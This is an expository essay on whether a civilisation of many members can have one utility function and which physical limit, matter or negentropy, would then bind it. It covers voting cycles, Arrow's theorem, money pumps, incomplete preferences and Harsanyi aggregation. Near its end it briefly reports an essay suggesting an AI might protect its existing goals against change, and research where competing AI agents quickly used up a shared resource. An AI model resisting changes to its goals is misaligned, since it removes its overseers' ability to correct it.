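# Whether a civilisation would have one utility function, and which physical limit it would then face

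## The question and the ideas it needs

Physicists and philosophers who write about the very distant future often treat a whole civilisation as one agent with one goal, then ask which physical limit would constrain it. That limit might be the matter within reach, the memory the civilisation can build, the speed of its computers, the delay on its signals, the time it has left, or the usable order in the universe, which physicists call negentropy. This approach treats two questions as one. The first is whether it makes sense to describe a civilisation of many members as pursuing one goal. The second is whether, if it does not, a different physical limit becomes the one that matters.

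A civilisation with a fixed stock of matter, say 100 units, can use it in several ways. It can run its computers on the stock today and get 100 units of computation. It can store the stock until each unit yields four times as much. Or it can use part of the stock for probes that claim more matter elsewhere. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that real civilisations may be storing their matter and sleeping until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. A single owner who cares only about total computation, and not about when it happens, will choose 400 units later over 100 now.

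Now suppose the civilisation is split into ten owners who draw on the same stock, each of whom cares about the computation it runs itself. If all ten wait, each ends with 40. If one owner takes the whole stock today while the others wait, it gets 100. If several take it today, they share the 100 and anyone who waited gets nothing. Each owner therefore does better by taking the stock today, whatever the others do, and all ten end with 10 each, though none of them is impatient. With two owners, each gets 200 if both wait, and an owner who takes the stock alone gets only 100. Waiting is then the better choice for an owner who thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of waiting too.

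The choice about probes can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a distant star system is worth 50 units to whoever arrives first, a slow probe uses 5 units and a fast one uses 15. A single owner sends the slow probe and gains 45. Two rivals who split the prize if they tie will both send fast probes, because each does better with a fast probe whatever the other sends. Against a slow rival, a fast probe gains 35 and a slow one gains 20. Against a fast rival, a fast probe gains 10 and a slow one loses 5. The two rivals therefore gain 20 in total.

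### Preferences, utility functions and groups

An agent prefers one option to another if it would pick that option when it could have either. Most options have uncertain outcomes, so the agent is usually choosing among gambles. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. The agent need not store or calculate these numbers, as long as it chooses as though it did.

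John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent has a utility function in this sense exactly when its preferences meet four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or judge them equally good. Transitivity requires that if it prefers waiting to computing now, and computing now to spreading, it also prefers waiting to spreading. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If computing now ranks between waiting and spreading, some gamble between waiting and spreading must be exactly as good as computing now for certain. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when it compares them. If it prefers waiting to computing now, it must also prefer a 30% chance of waiting to a 30% chance of computing now when the other 70% is the same in both.

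Continuity also shows where the numbers come from. We can give spreading the value 0 and waiting the value 1. If the agent finds computing now exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of waiting and a 60% chance of spreading, then computing now has the value 0.4. An even gamble between waiting and spreading is worth 0.5, so the agent should prefer it to computing now. We chose 0 and 1 arbitrarily, so we can't add one agent's numbers to another's without first deciding how the two scales compare.

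Preferences that meet the four axioms are coherent. Coherence does not restrict what an agent wants. An agent devoted to filling galaxies with cathedrals can be as coherent as one devoted to computation.

One can also ask whether a group's preferences depend on those of its members. Economists usually require at least the Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer an option whenever every member prefers it. If the joint behaviour of the ten owners who grab the stock is treated as a choice, it fails this condition, because each of them would have preferred 40 to 10. The condition does not determine what the group should prefer when members disagree, which is far more common.

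### What it could mean for a civilisation to be unified

Much of the discussion uses the word "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. Bostrom also counts a world where all advanced cultures have come to share the same values, and one where a moral code spreads because its followers give each other preferential treatment. Any of these could solve worldwide coordination problems, such as an arms race or the grab for the stock described above. A government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach,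 but several singletons could exist if they were too far apart to affect one another.

That breadth is useful to Bostrom, who wants one word for everything that solves such problems. But it also makes three claims easy to confuse: that the members share values, that the group's choices fit one utility function, and that one authority decides. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent", which describes the group's choices but leaves open who makes them. Sandberg and colleagues treat whole civilisations as singletons but assume very good rather than perfect coordination.

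Shared values do not guarantee coherent choices by the group. The ten owners all value computation, but each values its own, so together they lose three quarters of what they could have had. Even if every owner wanted the largest total, no matter who ran it, they could still disagree about whether better conditions were coming. Some would then use up the stock while others tried to guard it.

A single authority does not guarantee consistent preferences either. A council with full control of the stock might order storage, burn half the store after a different faction wins a vote, and then use a lot of resources to replace what it burned. One body makes all these decisions, but no single ranking of outcomes for the stock fits them. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for such a council, since a singleton may contain agents with very different goals and its inhabitants or their representatives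 may set its course.

Members with different values can also act as a single agent. For example, one owner may want music and another mathematical proofs. They make an enforceable agreement, which both can rely on even if one would later gain by breaking it. Under the agreement, they count an hour of music and a page of proof as equally valuable and use their joint stock to produce the highest total value. Their choices then fit one utility function, though each still wants what it wanted before and neither rules the other.

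The claim about choices bears more directly on physical limits than the other two, because a civilisation's choices determine what it does with its matter. A civilisation therefore counts as unified if its choices as a whole fit one utility function, whatever arrangement brings this about, and as divided if they do not.

### Entropy and negentropy

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. Negentropy is the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy.

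Suppose two identical metal blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, each take one joule to warm by one degree. If they touch, heat flows until both are at 250 kelvin. Their total energy stays the same, but their total entropy rises. The cold block gains about 0.916 joules per kelvin of entropy (the natural logarithm of 250/100) and the hot block loses about 0.470 (the natural logarithm of 400/250), so the pair gains 0.446. This is the negentropy the pair had at the start, and it falls to zero when the temperatures become equal. An engine running between the blocks could do useful work while their temperatures differed, but not afterwards.

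Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, use a hot part and a cold part like these to show what negentropy makes possible. Their engine powers a device that resets computer memory to zero and moves the memory's disorder into the colder part, until the two temperatures meet. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, so the two blocks would allow about 4.7 × 10²² erasures. Even a computer designed to waste nothing needs some erasures, because correcting errors requires erasing information. Negentropy also limits activities other than computing. Bennett and his co-authors mention art projects on the scale of a galaxy, where friction plays the part that errors play in a computer.

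Energy is a poor measure of this budget. Robin Hanson, the economist of the three, wrote on a mailing list in 1997: "Negentropy is the real resource; not free energy." Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. The programmer Wei Dai quoted Hanson's message in *Re: the ultimate refrigerator* (1997) and replied that the negentropy an agent can get from its free energy is at most that energy divided by the temperature of the source it draws on. The most negentropy a joule can yield is therefore a hundred times greater at 3 kelvin than at 300. Proposals to wait for a colder universe start from this ratio, as does Dai's proposal that a civilisation pool its matter in one black hole, which would be colder still.

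### Binding limits

A civilisation can be short of one resource and have plenty of another. Suppose it wants to run simulated minds, and each mind takes 2 units of matter and 5 units of negentropy. It has 100 units of matter and 150 of negentropy. The matter is enough for 50 minds but the negentropy is enough for only 30, so it runs 30 minds and has 40 units of matter left over. Another 10 units of matter would not let it run any more minds, but another 5 units of negentropy would let it run 31.

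A limit is binding if relaxing it slightly would let the agent achieve more of its goal. Here the binding limit is negentropy. Economists call the gain from one more unit of a resource its shadow price. In this example, the shadow price of negentropy is a fifth of a mind and that of matter is zero. These values hold only near the present stock. With 250 units of negentropy, the civilisation can run 50 minds, which uses all its matter. Beyond that point, more negentropy adds no minds unless the civilisation also gets more matter.

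A civilisation with the same stock and the same physics might instead want to preserve records, and need 2 units of matter and 1 of negentropy for each archive. Its negentropy would be enough for 150 archives but its matter for only 50, so matter would be the limit.

The binding limit also affects how a civilisation should behave. Bennett and his co-authors point out that running a computation faster creates more entropy at each step, while running it slowly leaves more time for errors. If negentropy is what the civilisation lacks, there is a best speed between the two. A civilisation that lacks hardware instead no longer has the same reason to choose that speed, because its scarce machines get less done when they run slowly.

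### The inference and what it assumes

These ideas suggest that a unified civilisation would treat everything it owns as one budget and, having no need to hurry, would conserve its total negentropy. A divided civilisation could not do this, because one part might take what another had saved. Its parts would race to claim territory first, so they would be limited by the territory available and the speed at which they could reach it.

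Sandberg and colleagues reason about patient, well-coordinated civilisations and conclude that they do best by waiting. Bostrom says a singleton could prevent several disasters, including a colonisation race that uses up common resources, and cites a model by Hanson that predicts such a race when there is no singleton. A commenter on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a LessWrong post about very fast minds, argues that unless one singleton dominates completely, somebody is almost certain to expand, whatever most of the others prefer.

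The half about the unified civilisation rests on at least three premises unrelated to unity, one of which is that the civilisation is patient. An agent's discount rate is the rate at which it values a benefit less the later it comes. The single owner with 100 units will compute at once if it values the later computation at less than a quarter of the same amount today. Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that a machine's discount rate would depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can plan, not on how fast it thinks.

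Another premise is that value keeps growing with computation. This fails for an owner whose wants are fully met by 100 units of computation, who would gain nothing from having 400. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and they measure how much value a civilisation could create by how much information it could process and store.

The remaining premise is that no outside rival will take what the civilisation saves. Even a perfectly unified civilisation can have neighbours. If there is more than a three-in-four chance that one of them seizes the stock during the wait, the civilisation expects fewer than 100 units from waiting and does better to compute now. Sandberg and colleagues list the ability to hold territory against other civilisations as a separate assumption from internal coordination.

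## When a group's choices fit one utility function

Every member of a civilisation can have coherent preferences while the civilisation's choices fit no utility function. The best-known example comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who noticed in the 1780s that majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose a council of three equal-sized factions controls a stock of matter and is considering three plans. Spend means computing with the stock now, Wait means storing it until the universe is colder, and Expand means turning it into probes.

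| Faction | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spenders | Spend | Wait | Expand |
| Savers | Wait | Expand | Spend |
| Settlers | Expand | Spend | Wait |

Spenders and settlers prefer Spend to Wait, so Spend beats Wait. Spenders and savers prefer Wait to Expand, so Wait beats Expand. But savers and settlers prefer Expand to Spend, so Expand beats Spend. A utility function for the council would have to give Spend a higher number than Wait, Wait a higher number than Expand, and Expand a higher number than Spend, which is impossible.

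The council still has to choose a plan, and the order of the votes determines which one. If it votes on Spend against Wait and then puts the winner against Expand, it chooses Expand. Starting with Wait against Expand leads to Spend, and starting with Expand against Spend leads to Wait. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three plans, and an observer who knew every member's ranking still couldn't predict the result without knowing the agenda.

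If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce a circle. Real voters don't choose at random, and fairly mild agreement among them prevents circles. For example, if the settlers disliked Spend more than Wait, no faction would rank Wait last, and Wait would beat both other plans.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take the members' rankings of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group, and he set several conditions:

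- The rule must work for every combination of rankings the members might have.
- The group's ranking must be complete and transitive.
- The rule must meet the Pareto condition.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is different from the independence axiom for gambles.
- No member may be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

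No rule meets all these conditions for a finite group of two or more members, so a civilisation that wants a single ranking has to give up one of the conditions.

The group could stop requiring its rule to work for every combination of members' rankings. Majority voting would be good enough if upbringing or shared evidence had convinced all the members that Wait was at least tolerable, but only for as long as they all continued to think so.

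A civilisation can also have coherent preferences by accepting a dictator. If the savers always get their way, for example, the civilisation's preferences are coherent as long as theirs are. A singleton run by one powerful machine would be another example. Or the civilisation could drop the Pareto condition by writing a ranking into its constitution and following it whatever the members want. It would then be coherent, but it might keep waiting even after every member had come to prefer Spend.

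Giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives is less drastic. Suppose each faction gives two points to its favourite plan, one to the next and none to the last. Each plan then gets three points, so the council ranks them as equals and the circle disappears. If the settlers then move Expand to second place, below Spend, Spend gets four points and Wait still gets three. The council now prefers Spend to Wait, although no faction has changed its mind about those two plans. A faction can therefore influence the choice between two plans by misreporting its opinion of a third.

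Arrow's rules also leave out how strongly members prefer one option to another. If members could put their utilities on a common scale, the group could add them up, as in John Harsanyi's theorem on weighted sums.

The civilisation could also do without a complete and transitive ranking. Majority voting does not guarantee transitivity, and a rule that requires everyone's consent does not guarantee completeness. When either property fails, no utility function fits the group's preferences. Arrow's theorem therefore allows a civilisation to have a single ranking only if it gives up one of the theorem's other conditions. Even then, the ranking covers only the plans themselves, and the group's choices among gambles must also meet the axioms of continuity and independence.

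### Groups that judge one question at a time

Members who all want the same thing can have a similar problem with their beliefs. Suppose three council members all want to maximise total computation. They agree that the council should wait if and only if the universe will cool enough and the store will be safe.

| Member | The universe will cool enough | The store will be safe | The council should wait |
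|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's judgements are consistent, but the majority's are not, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. A council that voted on these questions in different centuries might build a cold store after one vote, pay for guards after another, and then vote to use up the stock. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised the dilemma in 2002. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of judgements from each member, treat all members equally, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and proved that no such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

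List and Pettit concluded that a group has to reason as a whole to act as an agent. The council could vote only on whether the universe will cool and whether the store will be safe, and derive its decision from the answers. It would then wait, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Its judgement about waiting would still depend on its members' beliefs, but nobody could work it out from their opinions about waiting.

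List's later definition of an agent requires less than a utility function. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports it, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. A corporation can meet this definition, and so can a council with inconsistent goals, as long as it acts on them. Deriving decisions from agreed premises would make the council's beliefs consistent, but the votes of the spenders, savers and settlers would still form a cycle.

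### Whether an incoherent group loses its resources

The usual reason for expecting capable agents to be coherent is that incoherent ones waste resources. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay from the AI safety community, gives the example of a person who keeps paying for taxis because their preferences among cities are circular. Any consistent ranking of the cities would prevent this waste equally well.

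The council can waste its stock in the same way. Suppose it has 100 units of matter, is following Spend, and uses up one unit whenever it changes plans. Savers and settlers vote to change to Expand. Spenders and savers then vote to change to Wait, and spenders and settlers vote to go back to Spend. The council is following its original plan again, but it now has 97 units. Philosophers call this a money pump, because someone could keep taking the council's resources by selling it each change of plan.

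The argument requires each majority to want its change enough to give up a unit for it. If the spenders think Wait is only slightly better than Expand, they may vote against giving up a unit to switch, and the sequence of changes stops. The argument also requires the preferences to form a circle in which every step is a strict improvement. A council could prefer Spend to Expand and judge Wait equal to both, which violates transitivity without forming such a circle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic argument doesn't cover these cases. He discusses an extension by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson that replaces the options with lotteries.

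For this money pump to work, the council must also treat each vote as its last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on LessWrong, objects that an agent who looked at the whole series of offers could avoid the loss. Some philosophers have replied with money pumps that work on agents with foresight. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, for example, the agent reasons backwards from the last choice.

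A pump of this type could exploit the council through its agenda. The council first votes on whether to pay one unit to fix Spend permanently. If it declines, it votes on whether to fix Wait, and if it declines again, it chooses between Expand and Spend. The members know that Expand would win the last vote. A majority prefers Wait to Expand, so the council would fix Wait at the second vote. A majority also prefers Spend to Wait, even at the cost of a unit, so the council pays at the first vote. It could have had Spend for nothing by declining twice and then choosing it.

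Somebody must also present the choices to the council in a harmful order. A civilisation with no neighbours has no outsider to do this, but a faction that controls the agenda could. Physical losses don't require a trading partner, since turning matter into probes and back again uses up negentropy whoever proposes it.

A person whose choices go in a cycle bears the losses, but a group can put each loss on the members who voted against the change. Suppose each majority charges the one-unit fee for its change to the faction it outvoted. The spenders hand over the fee for the change to Expand, the settlers for the change to Wait and the savers for the return to Spend. No faction gives up anything for a change it voted for, yet each has lost a unit after the full cycle. If the fees go to another member instead of an outsider, the civilisation as a whole loses nothing, because the matter stays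 within it.

The last step in the argument is that losing resources leads a group to become coherent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that the risk of such losses pushes agents towards consistently doing whatever makes their favoured outcomes more likely. A person might notice the waste and stop, while a wasteful firm might go bankrupt. But a civilisation without rivals won't be eliminated for having 97 units instead of 100, so it has to reform itself. Every faction would gain from stopping immediately, but each wants to stop at a different plan and may keep the circle going in the hope of reaching one it prefers. Rival civilisations would create more pressure to become coherent if they competed long enough for small losses to matter.

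### Committees that need everyone's consent

A council can also lack a utility function without cycling between plans. Suppose it changes plans only if all three factions agree. Whatever plan it starts with, at least one faction will veto each alternative, so it keeps that plan and wastes nothing on changes.

The council has preferential gaps between the plans, which *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album can't choose between them, and may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Similarly, an extra unit of matter under Wait wouldn't persuade the spenders to give up Spend, and an extra unit under Spend wouldn't persuade the savers to give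 up Wait. The plans therefore can't all have the same utility, as they could if the council were indifferent.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth turned such committees into a general model in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He considers an agent that prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one. It won't swap a pizza with one topping for a pizza with the other. A committee of two behaves this way if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and each can veto a change. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't go in a circle, as long as the agent has a finite number of options and accepts a change only when it prefers the result. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

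The model also covers agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their present position. Wentworth's main example is a market, where later trades depend on how earlier ones distributed wealth among the traders. He argues that competition puts agents at a disadvantage if they waste resources, but usually not if their preferences depend on their history.

Thornley reaches a similar conclusion from the theorems themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments do show that certain beliefs can lead an agent to accept bets that are sure to lose, but they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

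The case for completeness depends on money pumps. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity as requirements of rationality. He finds what he considers compelling money pumps for the first three and something close to one for continuity. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the axioms other than completeness all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps.

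Suppose a committee prefers an archive of 100 records to one of 99, and has a preferential gap between either archive and a fleet of probes. It might trade the larger archive for the fleet, then the fleet for the smaller archive, and end up worse off. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that such an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. He argues that this policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences.

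A unanimity committee with coherent members meets the condition on transitivity, because if everyone prefers one plan to a second and the second to a third, everyone also prefers the first to the third. Majority voting fails the condition when the first plan beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The policy also requires a committee to record what it has turned down, and later members to feel bound by that record.

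Other philosophers defend preferences with gaps. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality doesn't require completeness or transitivity. It requires only that an agent's preferences never form a circle containing a strict preference, even if the other steps are between equally good options. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find that arguments like the one with the egg, which use small improvements to reveal gaps, need not show any problem for rational choice.

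### Whether a committee would give up its vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind about his committees. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members could do better by signing a contract. In its example, David and John share a pizza. David gives anchovy a utility of 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1, while John gives pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices. If a veto meant that two toppings were equally good, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but both David and John prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

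Suppose there is a 20% chance that John and David will have mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy instead, and an 80% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, David's expected utility is 2.6 and John's is 1.2. If both gave up their vetoes, John's would rise to 2.6 but David's would fall to 2.2, so David would refuse. Both do better with a lottery in which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one in four. They still end up with anchovy 80% of the time, but the other 20% is pepperoni instead of mushroom. This raises David's expected utility to 2.8 and John's to 1.4.

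Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have an incentive to keep signing such contracts until their joint choices fit a utility function. They acknowledge several limits. The members must agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find a lottery they all want. In the simplest version, they also have to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They might also fail to agree on how to share the gains. The contract must be enforceable, because John will want his veto back if someone offers anchovy. Irreversible choices make this harder, because a member who gives way on one may never recover the loss.

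*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an August 2023 LessWrong post, gives a formal reply. It proposes that an agent compare whole plans instead of single trades, and pick a plan that is acceptable now and was not worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. The post proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can then avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. If David and John knew that an offer of anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, they could agree to both trades together, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

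The post also considers whether such an agent's preferences would become complete over time. It compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have picked the water when it set out. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, the post proves that their preferences never become entirely complete. If no new options appear, none of the gaps in their preferences close. A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objects that the rule only moves this completion to the start, because the agent settles its later choices when it picks a plan.

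The objection is partly right. A committee that compared whole plans wouldn't keep both vetoes in the pizza example, because both members prefer the contract. But several other plans also survive the comparison, and the committee's preferences don't determine which one it picks. The formal reply therefore refutes the claim that gaps in preferences must leave an agent worse off. Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies best to committees that decide on each offer as it comes, which may be common.

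A civilisation without a utility function can still conserve its stock. For example, ten owners of a shared stock might all do better if everyone waits. If nobody can draw on the stock without everyone's consent, they will all refuse to divide it now. They save it because of this rule, and don't need a common ranking of everything they might do with it later. However, the rule also lets a single member who wants the stock left untouched keep all of it idle forever.

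### Agents made of coalitions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) examine when members would gain from forming a larger agent. They treat an agent as a set of probabilities for the outcomes it expects and favours. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A member benefits from joining a group if its average utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

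Suppose two members each give a 90% probability to a shared archive. One gives 9% to music and 1% to proofs, and the other does the opposite. If the group averages these numbers, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, it gives 90% to the archive and 5% to each of the others. Average utility then falls from about −0.36 to −0.45 for both members. The group could instead multiply the two members' probabilities for each outcome, take the square root and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The archive then gets 93.75% and the others about 3.1% each, and average utility rises to about −0.32 for both. Multiplying favours outcomes that neither member considers unlikely.

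Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Multiplying can benefit everyone only if there are at least three possible outcomes, and even then no choice of weights works for some groups. Lee and colleagues chose this measure of utility because it matches how developers train language models to predict text. A faction in a civilisation may value outcomes differently, so the result shows that mergers can benefit every member in one model, but we can't infer from it how common such mergers would be.

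*Coalitional agency*, an essay about the goals of future AI systems, gives a reason a coalition might not become an agent with one simple goal. It starts from Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals all have reason to preserve those goals, and suggests that an AI might also protect its existing goals. Factions in a civilisation might then accept a contract on how to use the stock but resist changes to their goals.

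*Hierarchical Agency* argues that the field still lacks a good mathematical account of agents made of other agents. It calls for one that describes the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing. A theory of members voting on a contract does not do this.

### Fitting past choices and predicting new ones

Any record of past choices fits some utility function if outcomes can be described in enough detail. We can give the value 1 to the exact history that took place and 0 to every other. By this measure, even the council that burned half its store and then replaced it maximised its utility. But we can't use this function to predict the council's next vote, because we can fill in its values only after the event.

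People usually describe a group as one agent because this helps them predict what it will do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a study of when this makes sense, treats such descriptions as approximations that can still be useful. It also mentions research in which competition led individually rational AI agents to use up a shared resource quickly. Someone who modelled the ten owners as one patient agent would expect them to wait, and would be wrong if each owner could freely draw on the stock.

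To find out which limit is binding, we need to know what a civilisation would do with slightly more of each resource. For that, we need a utility function that we can estimate from some of the civilisation's choices and then test on others, not just one that fits its past choices.

Suppose a civilisation can move matter and negentropy freely between two stars and cares only about its total stock of each. At one star, it gives up 3 units of matter to get 1 unit of negentropy. If one utility function fits its choices and its circumstances haven't changed, it should refuse to give up 1 unit of negentropy for 2 units of matter at the other star, because the two exchanges together would leave it with one less unit of matter and no more negentropy. A council with shifting majorities might accept both exchanges, and we would need to know which faction had won the vote at each star to predict that.

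## Combining members who differ in values, beliefs and patience

Arrow's theorem does not rule out adding up members' utilities, perhaps giving some members more weight than others. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a group must add them under two assumptions. The first is that the preferences of each member and of the group among gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The second is Pareto indifference, which means that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, apart from a constant that affects no choice.

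Suppose a civilisation has two members, A and B. Turning the stock of matter into music is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, turning it into proofs is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, and losing it is worth 0 to both. The group values music at 3, proofs at 1 and the loss at 0. Turning the stock into a museum is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B. A gamble with a 40% chance of music, a 20% chance of proofs and a 40% chance of losing the stock has the same expected utility for each member as the museum, so both members are indifferent between the two, and the group must be as well. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 to the group, so the museum is also worth 1.4. The same method gives the group's value for every other outcome, with a weight of 3 on A's utility and 1 on B's.

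The general proof works the same way. Pareto indifference means that the group's value for a gamble depends only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two gambles mixes each member's expected utilities in the same proportions, and the group's as well. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, preserves these mixtures. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, and several later authors supplied new proofs.

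Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, so a group could count a member's gain as a loss. To make every weight positive, we can require the group to prefer an option whenever at least one member prefers it and no member prefers the alternative. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group that nearly meets the Pareto condition has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

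The theorem also extends to members who can't rank every pair of options. A set of utility functions can represent such a member, who prefers one option to another only when every function in the set favours it. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports that each of the group's utility functions is then a weighted sum of functions from the members' sets. It also considers requiring that if no member thinks one option is at least as good as another, the group doesn't think so either. The group must then take every combination of the members' functions into account, so it can't ignore some combinations to settle questions that a member leaves undecided.

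### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, and they can determine which physical limit is binding. Suppose A wants simulated minds and B wants archives, with the same resource requirements and stock as in the earlier example. If the weights make a mind worth less than an archive, the civilisation builds 50 archives and runs out of matter. If they make a mind worth more than five archives, it runs 30 minds and runs out of negentropy. If a mind is worth between one and five archives, it makes 25 of each and runs out of both.

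Harsanyi favoured equal weights. He imagined someone judging a society while having an equal chance of taking any member's place. That person's expected utility is the average of the members' utilities. As *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out, he thought equal weighting followed from rationality without any further ethical assumption. *Measure of Morality* (2025) instead assumes impartiality directly, by requiring that the group's ranking stay the same when members swap utilities.

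But equal weights mean little until the members' utilities are on a common scale. We could set each member's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but a member who barely cares about the result would then count as much as one whose survival depends on it.

Critics of Harsanyi, including the economist Amartya Sen, have also questioned whether these utilities measure well-being, since they come from choices among gambles and partly reflect attitudes to risk. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that the group's choices are morally right, but it doesn't affect the claim that those choices fit one utility function.

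### One galaxy and two claimants

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum of utilities ignores whether a procedure is fair. Suppose A and B both want a galaxy that they can't divide. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. If both have a weight of 1, the total is 1 whoever gets the galaxy. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the total is still 1. A group that ranks options by this total should therefore be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the galaxy to A. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives B a chance.

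A group that agrees with Diamond violates the independence axiom. It is indifferent between A having the galaxy and B having it, so the axiom requires it to be indifferent between giving the galaxy to A for certain and tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it, yet it prefers the coin toss. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals but not for groups.

Harsanyi replied in the 1970s that groups are not exempt from the rules of rational choice, and that a lottery has no moral value in itself. He argued that luck had already determined who was in A's position and who was in B's, and that another draw wouldn't improve matters.

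Diamond's view also makes it hard for a group to act on the result of a coin toss. Suppose the group gives up 1% of the galaxy's matter to hold a toss between A and B, and A wins. The group can now give the galaxy to A or give up more of the matter to toss again, and its original reason for tossing still applies. It can stop by recognising that B has already had a fair chance, but its preferences then depend on how A got the galaxy as well as on who has it.

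A group might keep both fairness and its utility function by treating "A wins a fair draw" and "A receives the galaxy by decree" as different outcomes and valuing the fair draw more. If A and B themselves care about fair treatment, their own utilities will reflect this and Harsanyi's sum still works. If only the group cares, it prefers the fair draw even though both members are indifferent between the two outcomes, which violates Pareto indifference.

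### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that members agree on the probabilities in every gamble. To allow for disagreement, economists use the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which each person has their own probabilities as well as their own utilities.

Suppose plan X gives the whole stock to A if event E occurs and to B if it doesn't. A thinks E has a probability of 0.9, and B thinks it has a probability of 0.1. Plan Y divides the stock between them. Each member values the whole stock at 1, getting nothing at 0, and a share under plan Y at 0.6.

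| Who evaluates the plans | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, who expects E | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B, who doesn't expect E | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| An agent that averages their beliefs and utilities | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both members prefer X, but the averaging agent picks Y. Under X, one member gets the stock and the other gets nothing, so the average utility is 0.5 whether or not E occurs. Changing the agent's beliefs makes no difference as long as the weights are equal.

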